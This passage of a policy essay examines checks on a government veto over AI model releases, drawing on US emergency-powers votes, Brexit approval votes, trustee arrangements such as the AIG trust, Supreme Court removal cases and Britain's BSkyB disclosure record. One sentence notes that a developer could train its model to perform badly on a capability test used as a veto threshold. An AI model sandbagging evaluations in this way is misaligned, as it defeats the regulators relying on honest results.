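Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate, so each of these measures needed Republican votes to pass. Twelve Republican senators voted for the first measure to end the border emergency, but the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. The emergency lasted until President Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

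Under an approval rule, the same votes would have ended the emergency, because Trump did not have a majority in either chamber. Some Republicans may have voted against him because they knew his veto would keep their vote from having any effect, and they might have backed him if the wall had depended on it. But the House's Democratic majority could still have ended the emergency without any Republican votes.

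Disapproval can fail even when opposition is much broader. In 1986, 66 senators voted to override President Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, one fewer than they needed. Disapproval succeeds more easily when the president is willing to sign the resolution. In April 2023, President Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the national emergency over Covid-19, which the White House had already planned to end the following month.

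When one party controls the White House and Congress, opponents may not get a vote. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, to end the emergency that Trump had used to justify tariffs on Canada. But House Republicans had already passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward the law's deadline for a vote, so their leaders did not have to schedule one. Congress can write a fast procedure into a statute, but each chamber sets its own rules and can suspend the procedure by majority vote.

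### When an affirmative vote stopped a government

The British Parliament has used an approval vote to stop an executive. Section 13 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 barred the government from ratifying an agreement on leaving the EU unless the House of Commons voted for it. In January 2019 the Commons rejected Prime Minister Theresa May's agreement by 432 votes to 202, with 118 members of her Conservative Party voting against it. May lost again in March, by 391 to 242, and later that month lost a vote on part of the deal by 344 to 286. She resigned without ratifying the agreement.

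The rule for inaction was crucial here too. May could not ratify her agreement without Parliament's approval, so members who agreed on nothing else could defeat her. But no alternative had a majority, and Britain would have left the EU without an agreement at the end of March if the two sides had not postponed the date. An AI law that required legislative approval would need to specify just as clearly what happened to the model while approval was pending.

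May also led a minority government. Boris Johnson, the next prime minister, won a majority of 80 seats in December 2019. In January 2020 Parliament passed a law that implemented his own agreement and repealed section 13. A legislature with a loyal majority can therefore repeal its own check as easily as it can approve what the leader wants.

Congress lost part of the border dispute for a different reason. Its vote on spending limited Trump to $1.375 billion under the new budget, but the emergency law gave him another source of money. A rule requiring approval for AI vetoes would have the same gap unless the law also stopped a leader from using export powers instead.

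Congress is also too slow to vote on every release. Lawmakers could spend weeks on a model that its developer expects to replace within months, and they would have to judge evidence that most of them could not see. A developer named in a resolution might also claim that Congress was punishing it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Federal judges have rejected such claims by the software company Kaspersky and by TikTok, but in both cases the government had a plausible security reason. An approval vote makes more sense for an order that officials want to keep in force for months, or for a new category of vetoes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require such a vote for changes to its definition of a covered system.

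How well a legislative vote worked would depend on party control. Under a disapproval rule, Democrats would need many Republican votes to overturn an abusive veto by Trump, even if they controlled both chambers from January. Under an approval rule, the leaders of either chamber could end the veto by not scheduling a vote on the resolution to approve it. They could also end a justified veto this way, and a developer facing a long ban would have a strong reason to lobby them to do so.

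## Whether independent trustees stay independent

Officials and legislators have reasons to please their party's leader. A law could instead give the veto to independent trustees with a fixed mandate, whom the government could not lawfully instruct. An official who wanted to stop an AI model would have to persuade the trustees to use it. No government is known to have tried this with an AI developer, but the United States used trustees to hold its stake in an insurer it had rescued, and several news companies have used them to restrain their owners.

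### How a trustee-held veto works

Suppose Congress gives three trustees sole power to block a model. The commerce secretary can apply to them for an order, but the law forbids anyone to instruct them. The secretary or the president could still get around that rule by controlling the trustees' mandate, appointment, term, removal, funding, information or access to the courts.

The mandate states what the veto is for, and if it said only "the national interest", trustees could hardly refuse anything, and neither could judges. Appointment matters because whoever appoints the trustees can choose people who already agree with them and need no instructions. A short, renewable term works much like a threat of dismissal, since a trustee who wants another term will think about who grants it. An unrestricted power of removal lets a president dismiss a trustee immediately after a refusal.

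Control over the trustees' money and information is a less obvious threat to their independence. They need engineers who can test a model, and a president who could not dismiss them might cut their staff from 20 to two. They would then depend on the secretary's account of the danger. Even a trustee with a secure job will probably approve most requests, in good faith, after seeing only the secretary's evidence. The trustees also need the power to sue and their own lawyers. Without these, they could do little except complain if the secretary bypassed them and stopped a model with an export letter.

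### The AIG Credit Facility Trust

American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, nearly went bankrupt in September 2008 after huge losses on mortgage-linked products. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, lent it $85 billion. In return, AIG agreed to issue shares carrying 79.9% of the votes to a trust run by three trustees. According to Yale New Bagehot's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, the government later cut this to 77.9% because it had acquired an option on another 2%, and a total of 80% would have put AIG on the government's balance sheet.

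The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* gave two main reasons for using trustees: to avoid conflicts with the central bank's other duties and legal obstacles to government control of an insurer. Sources disagree about how serious those obstacles were. The Yale study reports that neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury had authority to own a controlling stake at the time. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) says its general counsel believed the bank could hold the shares, but that officials with confidential knowledge of markets and of AIG's customers should not vote them.

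The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) dealt with all seven points.

| Element | Terms of the AIG trust |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Vote the shares and sell them for the best value, without running AIG; vote for four listed changes to its charter and share terms |
| Appointment | The New York Fed chose the trustees after consulting the Treasury Department |
| Term | No fixed length |
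| Removal | The other two trustees could remove a colleague if they agreed; the New York Fed could do so for untrustworthiness, neglect of duty or certain criminal charges |
| Funding | AIG paid each trustee $100,000 a year, plus the trust's expenses |
| Information | The trustees could hire advisers and ask the New York Fed for what it knew as AIG's lender |
| Lawsuits | The New York Fed controlled the trustees' defence and usually chose their lawyers |

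These terms gave the trustees a good deal of freedom in ordinary votes. They could not elect anyone to AIG's board who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury Department within the past year. In its brief, the New York Fed said it could not remove a trustee over a business decision it disliked. But the trustees needed its approval to sell any shares. If they found the agreement unclear, they could wait for written instructions from the New York Fed, which they then had to follow. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington could also end the arrangement by withdrawing its authorisation.

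The trustees used their votes mainly to rebuild AIG's board, and by 2010 they had nominated 11 of its 13 directors. After a public outcry over bonuses, they asked the chief executive for a new pay policy that rewarded long-term results.

Their most contentious vote, in June 2009, concerned AIG's ordinary shares. AIG could issue 5 billion in total, and about 3 billion were already outstanding. To convert its stake into 77.9% of the company, the trust would have needed about 10.6 billion new shares (3 billion × 0.779 ÷ 0.221), but only 2 billion were available. The trustees voted for a 20-to-1 reverse split, which replaced every 20 shares with one. That left 150 million outstanding and 4.85 billion available, and the trust needed only about 530 million. Shareholders also voted on a proposal to authorise more shares directly, but the trustees had agreed not to vote on it because of a court challenge.

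AIG repaid the loan in January 2011. The trust converted its stake into nearly 563 million ordinary shares, handed them to the Treasury and dissolved. The trustees had been working on a plan to sell the shares, but the government probably never used it.

Critics doubted the trustees' independence because of their careers. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, Jill Considine had recently finished six years on its board, and Douglas Foshee chaired the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch, according to *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009). The trustees told Congress they had decided, at least at first, to use information from the New York Fed's staff and others instead of hiring their own analysts. They also said they judged this information themselves and hired advisers when they saw a need.

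The courts disagreed about how much those ties mattered. Starr, which had been one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government over the takeover (Wheeler, 2015, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA*). In 2012, a New York judge had held in a related case that the trustees' past jobs did not call their independence into question. Judge Thomas Wheeler disagreed and described the trust as a way around the Federal Reserve's lack of authority to own shares. The New York Fed replied in its brief that Wheeler had not identified any occasion when the trustees failed to use their own judgment. The Federal Circuit held in *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017) that shareholders had no standing to challenge the acquisition, which left the argument about independence unsettled.

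In *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, the law professor Verret (2009) was more worried about accountability. Verret objected that the trustees had to serve the Treasury's interests instead of the taxpayers', which might invite political lending. The agreement partly addresses this by defining the Treasury separately from the Treasury Department and directing the trust's proceeds to the government's general fund. Verret's complaint about the trustees' legal protection is more convincing. The trust had to cover a trustee's losses as long as the trustee had no reason to think the conduct unlawful, so a trustee who acted in bad faith but within the law could apparently lose a lawsuit and have the trust cover the losses.

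The AIG trust is weak evidence about how trustees respond to political pressure. The New York Fed's brief describes the government's aims and the trustees' as "in harmony", since both wanted AIG to recover. There is no well-known case of the trustees refusing something the government badly wanted. Trustees with a veto over AI models would have to refuse whenever a president tried to use the veto to punish a critic.

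### Reuters, *The Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*

Trustees at news companies have faced more direct conflicts, though with bidders and owners, not politicians.

The news agency Reuters created a Founders Share when it sold stock to the public in 1984. The trustees who controlled the share could outvote every other shareholder to stop a takeover, and the company's rules kept any single holding below 15%. The trustees had to uphold principles dating from 1941, the first of which was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.

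In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters, in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, about 53% of the combined business. The trustees supported the deal and let Woodbridge exceed the ownership limit, and the merger closed in April 2008. They had a reasonable case, because another of the principles required them to spare no effort in developing the business, and Woodbridge promised to uphold all of them. The Founders Share also survived in the new company. But one family took control despite a rule against control by one interest, because the trustees could waive the limit and had a second goal to justify doing so. If trustees held a veto over AI releases in order to protect both safety and American competitiveness, they could defend almost any decision by citing one goal or the other.

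At *The Times* of London, an editor's resignation bypassed the independent directors' veto over dismissals. Rupert Murdoch bought the paper and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. The British trade secretary approved the sale without a full competition inquiry, on condition that Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss an editor without the consent of most of the papers' independent directors. Murdoch made Harold Evans editor of *The Times* and, in March 1982, asked him to resign. Evans held out for about a week and then left. The independent directors never voted on a dismissal because Evans had formally resigned.

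The directors did better in 2013, when they withheld approval from John Witherow, Murdoch's choice as editor of *The Times*, partly because they feared a merger of the two papers. Witherow ran the paper anyway, as acting editor, until they approved him that September. The directors' powers had always depended on a minister being willing to keep them, and in 2022 the British government released the company from the 1981 conditions.

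Murdoch's News Corporation accepted a similar check when it bought Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. A special committee of five had to approve the appointment or removal of the managing editor. The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the takeover. He told staff that the new owners should choose their own editor. The committee complained that it had heard about his departure too late to act, but the next month it approved his successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of *The Times*.

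In both cases the owner needed consent to remove an editor but not to persuade one to resign. A better rule would treat every early resignation as a proposed removal. The resignation would take effect after, say, 30 days, during which the trustees could question the person in private and see any payment on offer. This would not keep someone who wanted to leave, and an editor who has accepted a settlement has little reason to describe the pressure to resign. Congress would need the same rule for the trustees themselves, since a president who cannot dismiss a trustee can still persuade one to resign by offering an ambassadorship.

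### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026 made it very difficult under American law to protect government trustees from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and said keeping the two commissioners would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

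The Court upheld the firings six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for officials without being able to dismiss them. He relied heavily on the debates of 1789, in which, in the majority's view, the First Congress recognised the power to dismiss officials as the president's own. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the same commission's members. It found that the commission exercised executive power when it made binding rules, decided cases against businesses and sued in federal court.

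Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause.

A trustee who could stop a company from releasing an AI model would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The board chair in the Larkmoor case could therefore lose the job for refusing, even with a fixed term.

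The Supreme Court made its one clear exception the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". By five votes to four, the Court let Cook stay while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. It also held that the for-cause protection is constitutional. The majority traced the Federal Reserve back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate the currency.

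An AI safety board has no such predecessor. Congress could try giving the veto to the Federal Reserve, but the Court's reasons for the exception concerned monetary policy, which has little to do with blocking an AI model. The dissenters didn't think even the existing exception was secure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

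*Cook* shows what strong protection looks like where it is lawful. The Court required some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, all before a final decision. It said "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, since otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext, but it did not fully define the term. Trump had publicly demanded Cook's resignation. If she had agreed, as Evans and Brauchli did, none of these protections would have helped her.

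### What Congress could still do

The Court left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from removal. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it held that patent judges could not be inferior officers while no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. AI trustees would struggle to qualify for the same reason if nobody in the government could overrule them.

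*Slaughter* also distinguished executive power from investigating and informing. Congress might therefore be able to protect an expert body that tests models and publishes its findings, while leaving the veto with an official whom the president can dismiss. The published findings would make a pretext for a veto harder to maintain, though the official could still ignore them. If the law required the experts' agreement for every veto, a court might decide that they were exercising executive power.

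Another option is a voting rule that still limits the board after members are dismissed. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the opposing party. The effect depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of votes or a share of the members in office. Suppose the president's party holds three of a board's five seats and the president fires the other two members. The remaining three could not impose a veto that required four votes, but they could impose one that required four-fifths of the members then in office, so the dismissals would have removed the check. Requiring four votes protects developers better, but it can also block justified action, as the Federal Election Commission's four-vote rule can.

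Congress should also plan for a court striking down the trustees' protection from being fired. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court removed the invalid protection and left the agency's powers in place. If it did the same to an AI trust, the trustees would keep the veto, but the president could fire them at will. Congress could write the law so that the veto ends if the protection does. A president who won in court would not then control the veto, but the public would lose a way to stop a dangerous model.

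### Private trustees with public power

Calling the trustees private does not solve the problem if a statute gives them power over other companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set maximum working hours for the rest of the industry. In 2002 Congress set up a private nonprofit corporation, run by a board, to regulate auditors. When an accounting firm challenged it, both sides agreed that the board's members were government officers, and in 2010 the Court struck down their extra protection from dismissal.

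*Slaughter* does not let a president dismiss trustees whose power comes from a company's own charter, because they exercise the company's rights and not the president's. Examples include the members of the committee at OpenAI's nonprofit that can halt a release, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, who were to gain the power to choose most of the company's directors. But a charter can usually be changed. Under the terms Anthropic announced, a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

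These arrangements avoid the constitutional problem partly because the government does not hold the veto. The AIG trust was only partly private, since a public body created it and chose private citizens to run it. If a similar trust held the government's golden share in an AI developer, a future president might argue that the trustees were executive officers and dismiss them. No court has clearly ruled on that argument. *Slaughter* would not apply to state trustees because it concerns the federal president, but Congress could override a state veto that conflicted with federal law.

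### Whether trustees answer to nobody

Trustees who are secure enough to refuse a president may also keep their jobs after making a terrible decision. Verret told Congress that a trust whose beneficiaries cannot hold the trustees accountable "isn't much of a trust at all". The majority in *Slaughter* said that officials independent of the president often defer to Congress instead.

A narrow mandate limits the damage trustees can do if they lose their independence. If they can only accept or reject a secretary's application, on listed grounds, they cannot start a campaign against a developer themselves. At worst, they would approve a bad veto or refuse a good one, and the law might let the secretary appeal a refusal to a court.

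If the trustees published their reasons, outsiders could judge how they used even that limited power. The AIG trustees had to keep minutes and report regularly, but they reported to the New York Fed, the body they were supposed to be independent of. AI trustees could publish each decision with the reasons, the votes and any dissent, and withhold only secret evidence. This would put some pressure on a trustee who treated two similar models differently, but publication alone cannot reverse a decision.

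Staggered terms let elected leaders change the trustees gradually. If five trustees served ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years, a president would fill two seats in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. If they served five-year terms, with one ending each year, the president would have appointed a majority by the third year. Early resignations would speed up either schedule. However, *Slaughter* largely defeats the purpose of staggering for federal trustees with a veto, because a president could dismiss members before their terms ended.

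The last reply is to let a court remove trustees for cause. Courts already remove private trustees for serious breaches of duty, and a company's charter could adopt the same standard for trustees with a veto over releases. But Congress could not give a court sole authority to remove a federal officer who exercises the president's power. Where the rule is available, the law or charter must also specify who can ask for a removal. If only the developer could, it would ask to remove strict trustees but not lenient ones. A state attorney general could have the same right, provided the attorney general had no part in choosing or paying the trustees.

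## Whether published criteria and disclosure restrain ministers

Most governments leave their vetoes with ministers, whom a president or prime minister can replace at will. A legislature can still restrain a minister by specifying in advance what the veto is for and by making the minister publish what happened in each case. Courts and newspapers can then use the published facts to check the decision against the criteria. Britain has tried both measures, and in its best-documented case a minister published hundreds of pages about a decision, but the most revealing messages stayed private.

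### A narrow ground and a broad one

A broad ground for blocking an AI model might read: "The secretary may block a release that would harm national security." A narrow one might read: "The secretary may block a release if an outside evaluator finds that the model, without expert help, can break into at least 10 of 50 test copies of control systems used by power and water companies, and that no model already on sale can do the same."

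Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer whose study annoyed the president, wants to release a model that breaks into four of the 50 systems, and a rival's model already on sale breaks into five. Under the broad ground, the secretary can block Larkmoor's model and truthfully say that it poses some risk. The secretary could also clear it and truthfully say that American developers need to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so the broad ground does not limit the decision. Under the narrow ground, the secretary cannot block the model, even though the president is annoyed with Larkmoor.

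Now suppose the model breaks into 12 systems and no other model breaks into nearly as many. Both grounds allow a veto, but because the law uses the word "may", the secretary can also choose not to veto the model if Larkmoor is a friend of the president. To guard against favouritism, the law would have to use "must", or allow exceptions only with published reasons.

Like the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, the narrow ground would miss dangers that nobody had listed. A developer could also train its model to do badly on that test. A legislature might therefore accept a broad ground for an emergency order lasting a few days and require a narrow one for any longer order.

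Other limits on a minister's power can make up for vague criteria. In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld two golden shares in Belgian energy companies, although the minister could use them to protect the loosely defined "national interest in the energy sector". The companies could act unless the minister objected, the minister had 21 days to oppose a transfer, and the power covered only strategic assets such as pipelines. The minister also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. On the same day, France lost a case over its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002) summarised the court's test as requiring "precise criteria which are known in advance". Belgium had never used its special rights when the dispute began in 1998, so the case doesn't show how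 a minister under political pressure would have behaved.

### What Britain publishes about its vetoes

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block acquisitions on national security grounds but does not define national security. The government had to publish a statement of how it expected to use its power to "call in" a deal for a full review. Under the statement, officials consider what the target company does, who is buying it and how much control the buyer would gain. Ministers must take the statement into account when they open a review, but it does not govern the final decision. To issue an order blocking a deal, the minister must find a risk to national security and reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. These criteria give buyers a rough idea of what to expect, but a minister could probably find that the sale of almost any leading AI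 developer meets them. The decision-maker is a serving politician, Louise Haigh since July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

The government must publish a notice whenever it makes a final order, which blocks or unwinds a deal or sets conditions on it. It need not publish anything about a deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). One notice, the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025), concerns a planned joint venture between a British materials company and a Chinese one. It names the companies, the minister's office, the legal power and the date the order took effect, and refers to "a detailed national security assessment", which is not public. Notices usually describe the kind of risk in a sentence or two, but they leave out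 the evidence, the officials' advice and the names of anyone who lobbied for or against the deal.

The Act sets the minimum contents of the government's annual reports, and ministers have published more than it requires. The UK government's report for 2023–24, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, added a breakdown of withdrawn deals by area of the economy. In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, up from 1,143 the year before, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, along with six that nobody had notified, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists 44 clearances after a call-in, nine final orders and four withdrawals. Final orders fell from 17 the year before, and only one of the nine blocked a deal outright,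 according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

An outsider can therefore look up nine cases by name. If a minister had used one of them to punish a critic, the notice would show that the critic had received an order. A favour to an ally would be much harder to find, because the government does not publish notices for the 1,166 notified deals that passed without a call-in or the 44 that it cleared after one. The four withdrawals are also anonymous, though some of those companies may have abandoned their deals after a private warning.

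The totals are too small to reveal bias. Suppose six of the 60 called-in deals involve companies that have criticised the government. A fair minister makes orders against critics at the overall rate of 15% (nine out of 60), and a vindictive one at twice that rate. If each case is independent, the fair minister would still make at least two orders against the six critics in about 22% of years, and the vindictive one in about 58%, so nobody could tell them apart from a single year's figures. Frontier AI models are released far less often than companies change hands, so statistics on AI vetoes would show very little, and a report on them would need to give reasons for each decision.

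Outsiders may also soon hear about fewer AI deals. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that proposed reforms would narrow the duty to notify AI acquisitions.

### Confidential review in the United States

The U.S. government reveals less about individual deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which split over Nippon Steel's bid, reports to Congress each year and then releases an unclassified version without company names, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Federal law keeps most of what companies file with the committee out of the public record.

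According to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, the committee accepted 207 full notices in 2025 and investigated 114 of them. Two led to presidential decisions, and companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reports that the committee attached conditions in 12% of cases and that more companies abandoned deals for national security reasons.

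| | Britain, year to March 2026 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,324 notifications | 207 full notices |
| In-depth reviews | 60 | 114 |
| Withdrawals | 4 | 61, of which 51 refiled |
| Conditions | 8 final orders, each with a public notice | About 12% of notices, without names |
| Final government vetoes or decisions announced by name | 1 blocked deal | 2 presidential decisions |

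Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over trade secrets, and it protects them from news of a security review, which can frighten off customers even if the deal turns out to be harmless. But it also makes political influence hard to detect. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether a company abandoned a deal because the risk was real, because the price no longer made sense, or because someone hinted that the president was displeased.

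In Britain, a journalist can at least ask why a named company had to accept conditions when a similar one did not. In the United States, a journalist would usually have to wait for the president to act or for the company to mention the review in its announcements. Neither country routinely publishes the calls and messages between companies and the politicians who decide.

### News Corporation's bid for BSkyB

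Those calls and messages became public in one British case, mostly by accident. In June 2010 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which owned 39.1% of the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, announced a bid for the rest. Its subsidiary News International owned *The Sun*, *The Times* and the *News of the World*. The fullest account is *Media Policy*, a chapter in the 2012 report of the Leveson Inquiry, a judge-led investigation of the British press.

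The Enterprise Act 2002 let the business secretary, Vince Cable, intervene on three media grounds: whether enough different people controlled the media, whether broadcasting offered range and quality, and whether media owners were committed to broadcasting standards. Guidance from 2004 said ministers would intervene in a case like this one only in exceptional circumstances. But the legal threshold was low, because Cable only had to believe that one of the grounds was, or might be, relevant.

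In June, Cable's officials saw no reason to intervene. In September, a specialist barrister advised, on much the same facts, that Cable was entitled to intervene and that refusing carried more legal risk. Cable intervened in November, citing the number of people in control of the media. Both views were defensible, so even a fairly specific ground left the minister with a choice. Cable carefully avoided meeting Rupert Murdoch's son James, who was leading the bid. But the department did not publish the arguments it received, and the law did not require Cable to explain the decision.

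The intervention required Ofcom, the media regulator, to report by the end of December. Before Ofcom reported, two *Daily Telegraph* reporters posing as constituents recorded Cable saying "I have declared war on Mr Murdoch". The *Telegraph*, whose owner opposed the bid, left the remark out of its first stories but denied trying to hide it. A whistleblower gave the transcript to the BBC's Robert Peston, who published the remark on December 21. Within hours, Prime Minister David Cameron handed the decision to Jeremy Hunt, the culture secretary.

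Hunt had publicly praised Murdoch's contribution to British television. A senior government lawyer, who had seen only his public comments, advised that they did not disqualify him. In a private memo in November, Hunt had told Cameron that blocking the bid would set back the British media for years. The lawyer later said that the memo would not have changed the advice. Hunt had also taken a call from James Murdoch on November 16 despite legal advice to stay out of the matter, according to Index on Censorship's *Hunt*. On the day of the transfer, after European regulators cleared the bid, Hunt had texted James Murdoch: "Great and congrats on Brussels, just Ofcom to go!"

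On December 31 Ofcom recommended a full review by the Competition Commission, because the deal might leave too few people in control of the news. News Corporation offered to turn Sky News into a separate company instead. In January 2011 Hunt told Parliament about the offer and published Ofcom's report, the official letters and the companies' arguments, with some passages removed. He kept asking Ofcom and the Office of Fair Trading for advice, even when the law did not require it, and gave News Corporation 24 hours to accept the regulators' main demands. The company agreed, even though one demand was an independent chair for Sky News, a post James Murdoch had wanted to keep. A public consultation drew more than 38,000 responses, most of them hostile, and the regulators used some to tighten the terms. On June 30 Hunt announced a provisional decision to accept the offer.

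Four days later, news broke that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. News Corporation announced the paper's closure that week. On July 11 it withdrew its offer to separate Sky News, and Hunt sent the bid to the Competition Commission. The company then abandoned the bid.

The private contacts came out in April 2012, when the Leveson Inquiry published 161 pages of News Corporation's emails. Hunt had told Frédéric Michel, the company's lobbyist, to use official channels. Michel turned to Hunt's political adviser, Adam Smith, instead. The Inquiry counted 191 phone calls, 158 emails and 799 texts from June 2010 to July 2011, over 90% of them between Michel and Smith. The civil servant in charge of the case exchanged 23 texts with Michel in about six months.

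Some of the messages were about publication. On the morning of Hunt's January statement, Michel complained that it had not said enough about the strength of the company's offer. Smith replied that officials could not call the proposals too brilliant, "otherwise people will call for them to be published". He told the Inquiry that this was a flippant attempt to placate Michel. Smith resigned soon after the emails came out, and both men gave evidence that May about allegations that he had acted as a back channel (Peck, 2012, *Leveson Inquiry, Week 20*).

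The Leveson Inquiry found nothing close to proof of a deal between Murdoch and the Conservatives. Cameron said its report showed that Hunt had not been biased, according to IBTimes UK's *Leveson Report*. But the Inquiry also called the contacts with Smith a "serious hidden problem". If Hunt had approved the bid and its opponents had sued, the messages would have given them a powerful argument that the process looked biased.

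### What procedure achieved and what scandal achieved

Procedure changed the terms of the bid. Hunt was sympathetic to News Corporation, yet he demanded more from it than its executives wanted to give, probably in part because Ofcom, an independent regulator, had given its advice publicly. In one email, Michel reported Smith as saying that Hunt would get "absolutely killed" in public debate for ignoring Ofcom. Smith did not remember saying so, and Michel often exaggerated. But Smith agreed that the company kept pressing the department to ignore Ofcom, which the department never did.

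Procedure did not stop the bid, though. By the end of June Ofcom was satisfied, the Office of Fair Trading's remaining doubts were about what would happen after ten years, and Hunt was close to approving the deal. The statutory grounds even helped the company. In April Hunt had replied to Lord Prescott, a former deputy prime minister, that phone hacking had no bearing on who controlled the media, and that considering it could expose the decision to a legal challenge. Narrow grounds are meant to keep a minister from punishing a company for something unrelated, but here they also kept out evidence that most people would want to weigh before trusting the company's promises. Hunt's officials advised that the hacking could matter only if it suggested that the company would break those promises.

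Journalists ended Cable's role through a deception that the press's own complaints body later ruled unjustified. The hacking scandal ended the bid. Nine months after the bid collapsed, a judge-led inquiry with legal powers found the private messages, most of them in News Corporation's records rather than the government's. Cameron had set up the inquiry because of phone hacking. Nobody at the time was looking for Smith's texts, and the bid's opponents did not know they had a good legal argument.

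Michel pushed hard and often failed, so the messages may not have changed anything. But outsiders could not have known that in 2011, and a different adviser or a weaker regulator might have given in.

### What ministers would have to disclose

Publishing only officials' requests to delay a release, as suggested in the Larkmoor case, would miss many threats and bargains, so a disclosure law should cover every contact about a pending decision. Officials would log each call, meeting and message within two days, including those of political advisers and anyone else acting for the minister. The developer would keep its own log. Most of the BSkyB messages came from the company's files, so comparing the two logs could show what either side had left out. A total as high as 799 texts would raise questions even before anyone read them.

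The log should also cover pressure from the company on the government. Norman Lamb, a member of Parliament from Cable's party, told the Inquiry that he met Michel in October 2010 and understood him to mean that News International's papers would turn against the party if Cable intervened. Michel denied making any threat. The Inquiry decided that he had not intended one but that Lamb could reasonably have heard one. It gave weight to a note that Lamb had written within days of the meeting. A developer whose chatbot answers millions of voters' questions about the government could give a similar hint.

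The log should record what each person asked for, because an entry such as "Call with Larkmoor, 15 minutes" would not reveal much. If the company asked for help with an export licence, for example, the entry would have to include that request. An official could still leave out a remark about the president's annoyance. But a false entry in a required record is riskier for the official than an unrecorded call, particularly if the company's log contradicts it.

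The government should publish its conditions too. Hunt released the terms that News Corporation had offered, but not the contracts that would have funded Sky News and licensed its brand, because they were commercially confidential. An AI developer would want similar protection for its prices and designs. Secrecy would be harder to justify for the amount of computing power the developer had promised the government, or for how officials planned to use it.

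Declarations of interest usually cover money, such as shares or a relative's job. Hunt's case suggests that they should also cover private statements. Nobody asked Hunt about his private statements on the day of the transfer, and he did not volunteer them. If he had been required to list every communication with or about the company in the past year, the list would probably have included the memo, the November phone call and the text about Brussels. The lawyers might still have cleared him, but they could have given him more specific advice about avoiding contact with the company.

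Officials would also have to explain why they let some cases go. Cable gave a good example, though only later, in evidence to the Inquiry. At about the same time as the BSkyB bid, Cable declined to intervene when Northern & Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express*, bought the broadcaster Channel 5. Cable's reasons were that Channel 5 got its news programmes from Sky News, and that the buyer's papers had 10% to 14% of the market, compared with 37% for News International's. Anyone can check those figures and decide whether they justify treating the two deals differently. An AI law could similarly require officials to publish the test results, the decision and a short reason for every model that came near the threshold for a veto.

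This record-keeping could do some harm. Engineers and officials need to discuss a model's flaws quickly and frankly, and customers might drop a developer if they learned that officials were asking questions about it. The government could publish the logs with its decision, or after 30 days if it made none. That would protect ordinary conversations, but a threatened company might give in during those 30 days. Determined people would also meet privately and keep no record. The law could let a court set aside a decision if someone had hidden a contact, which would give rivals and journalists a stronger reason to look for one, but this would not help where a company had already given in to a threat.

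### Secret evidence

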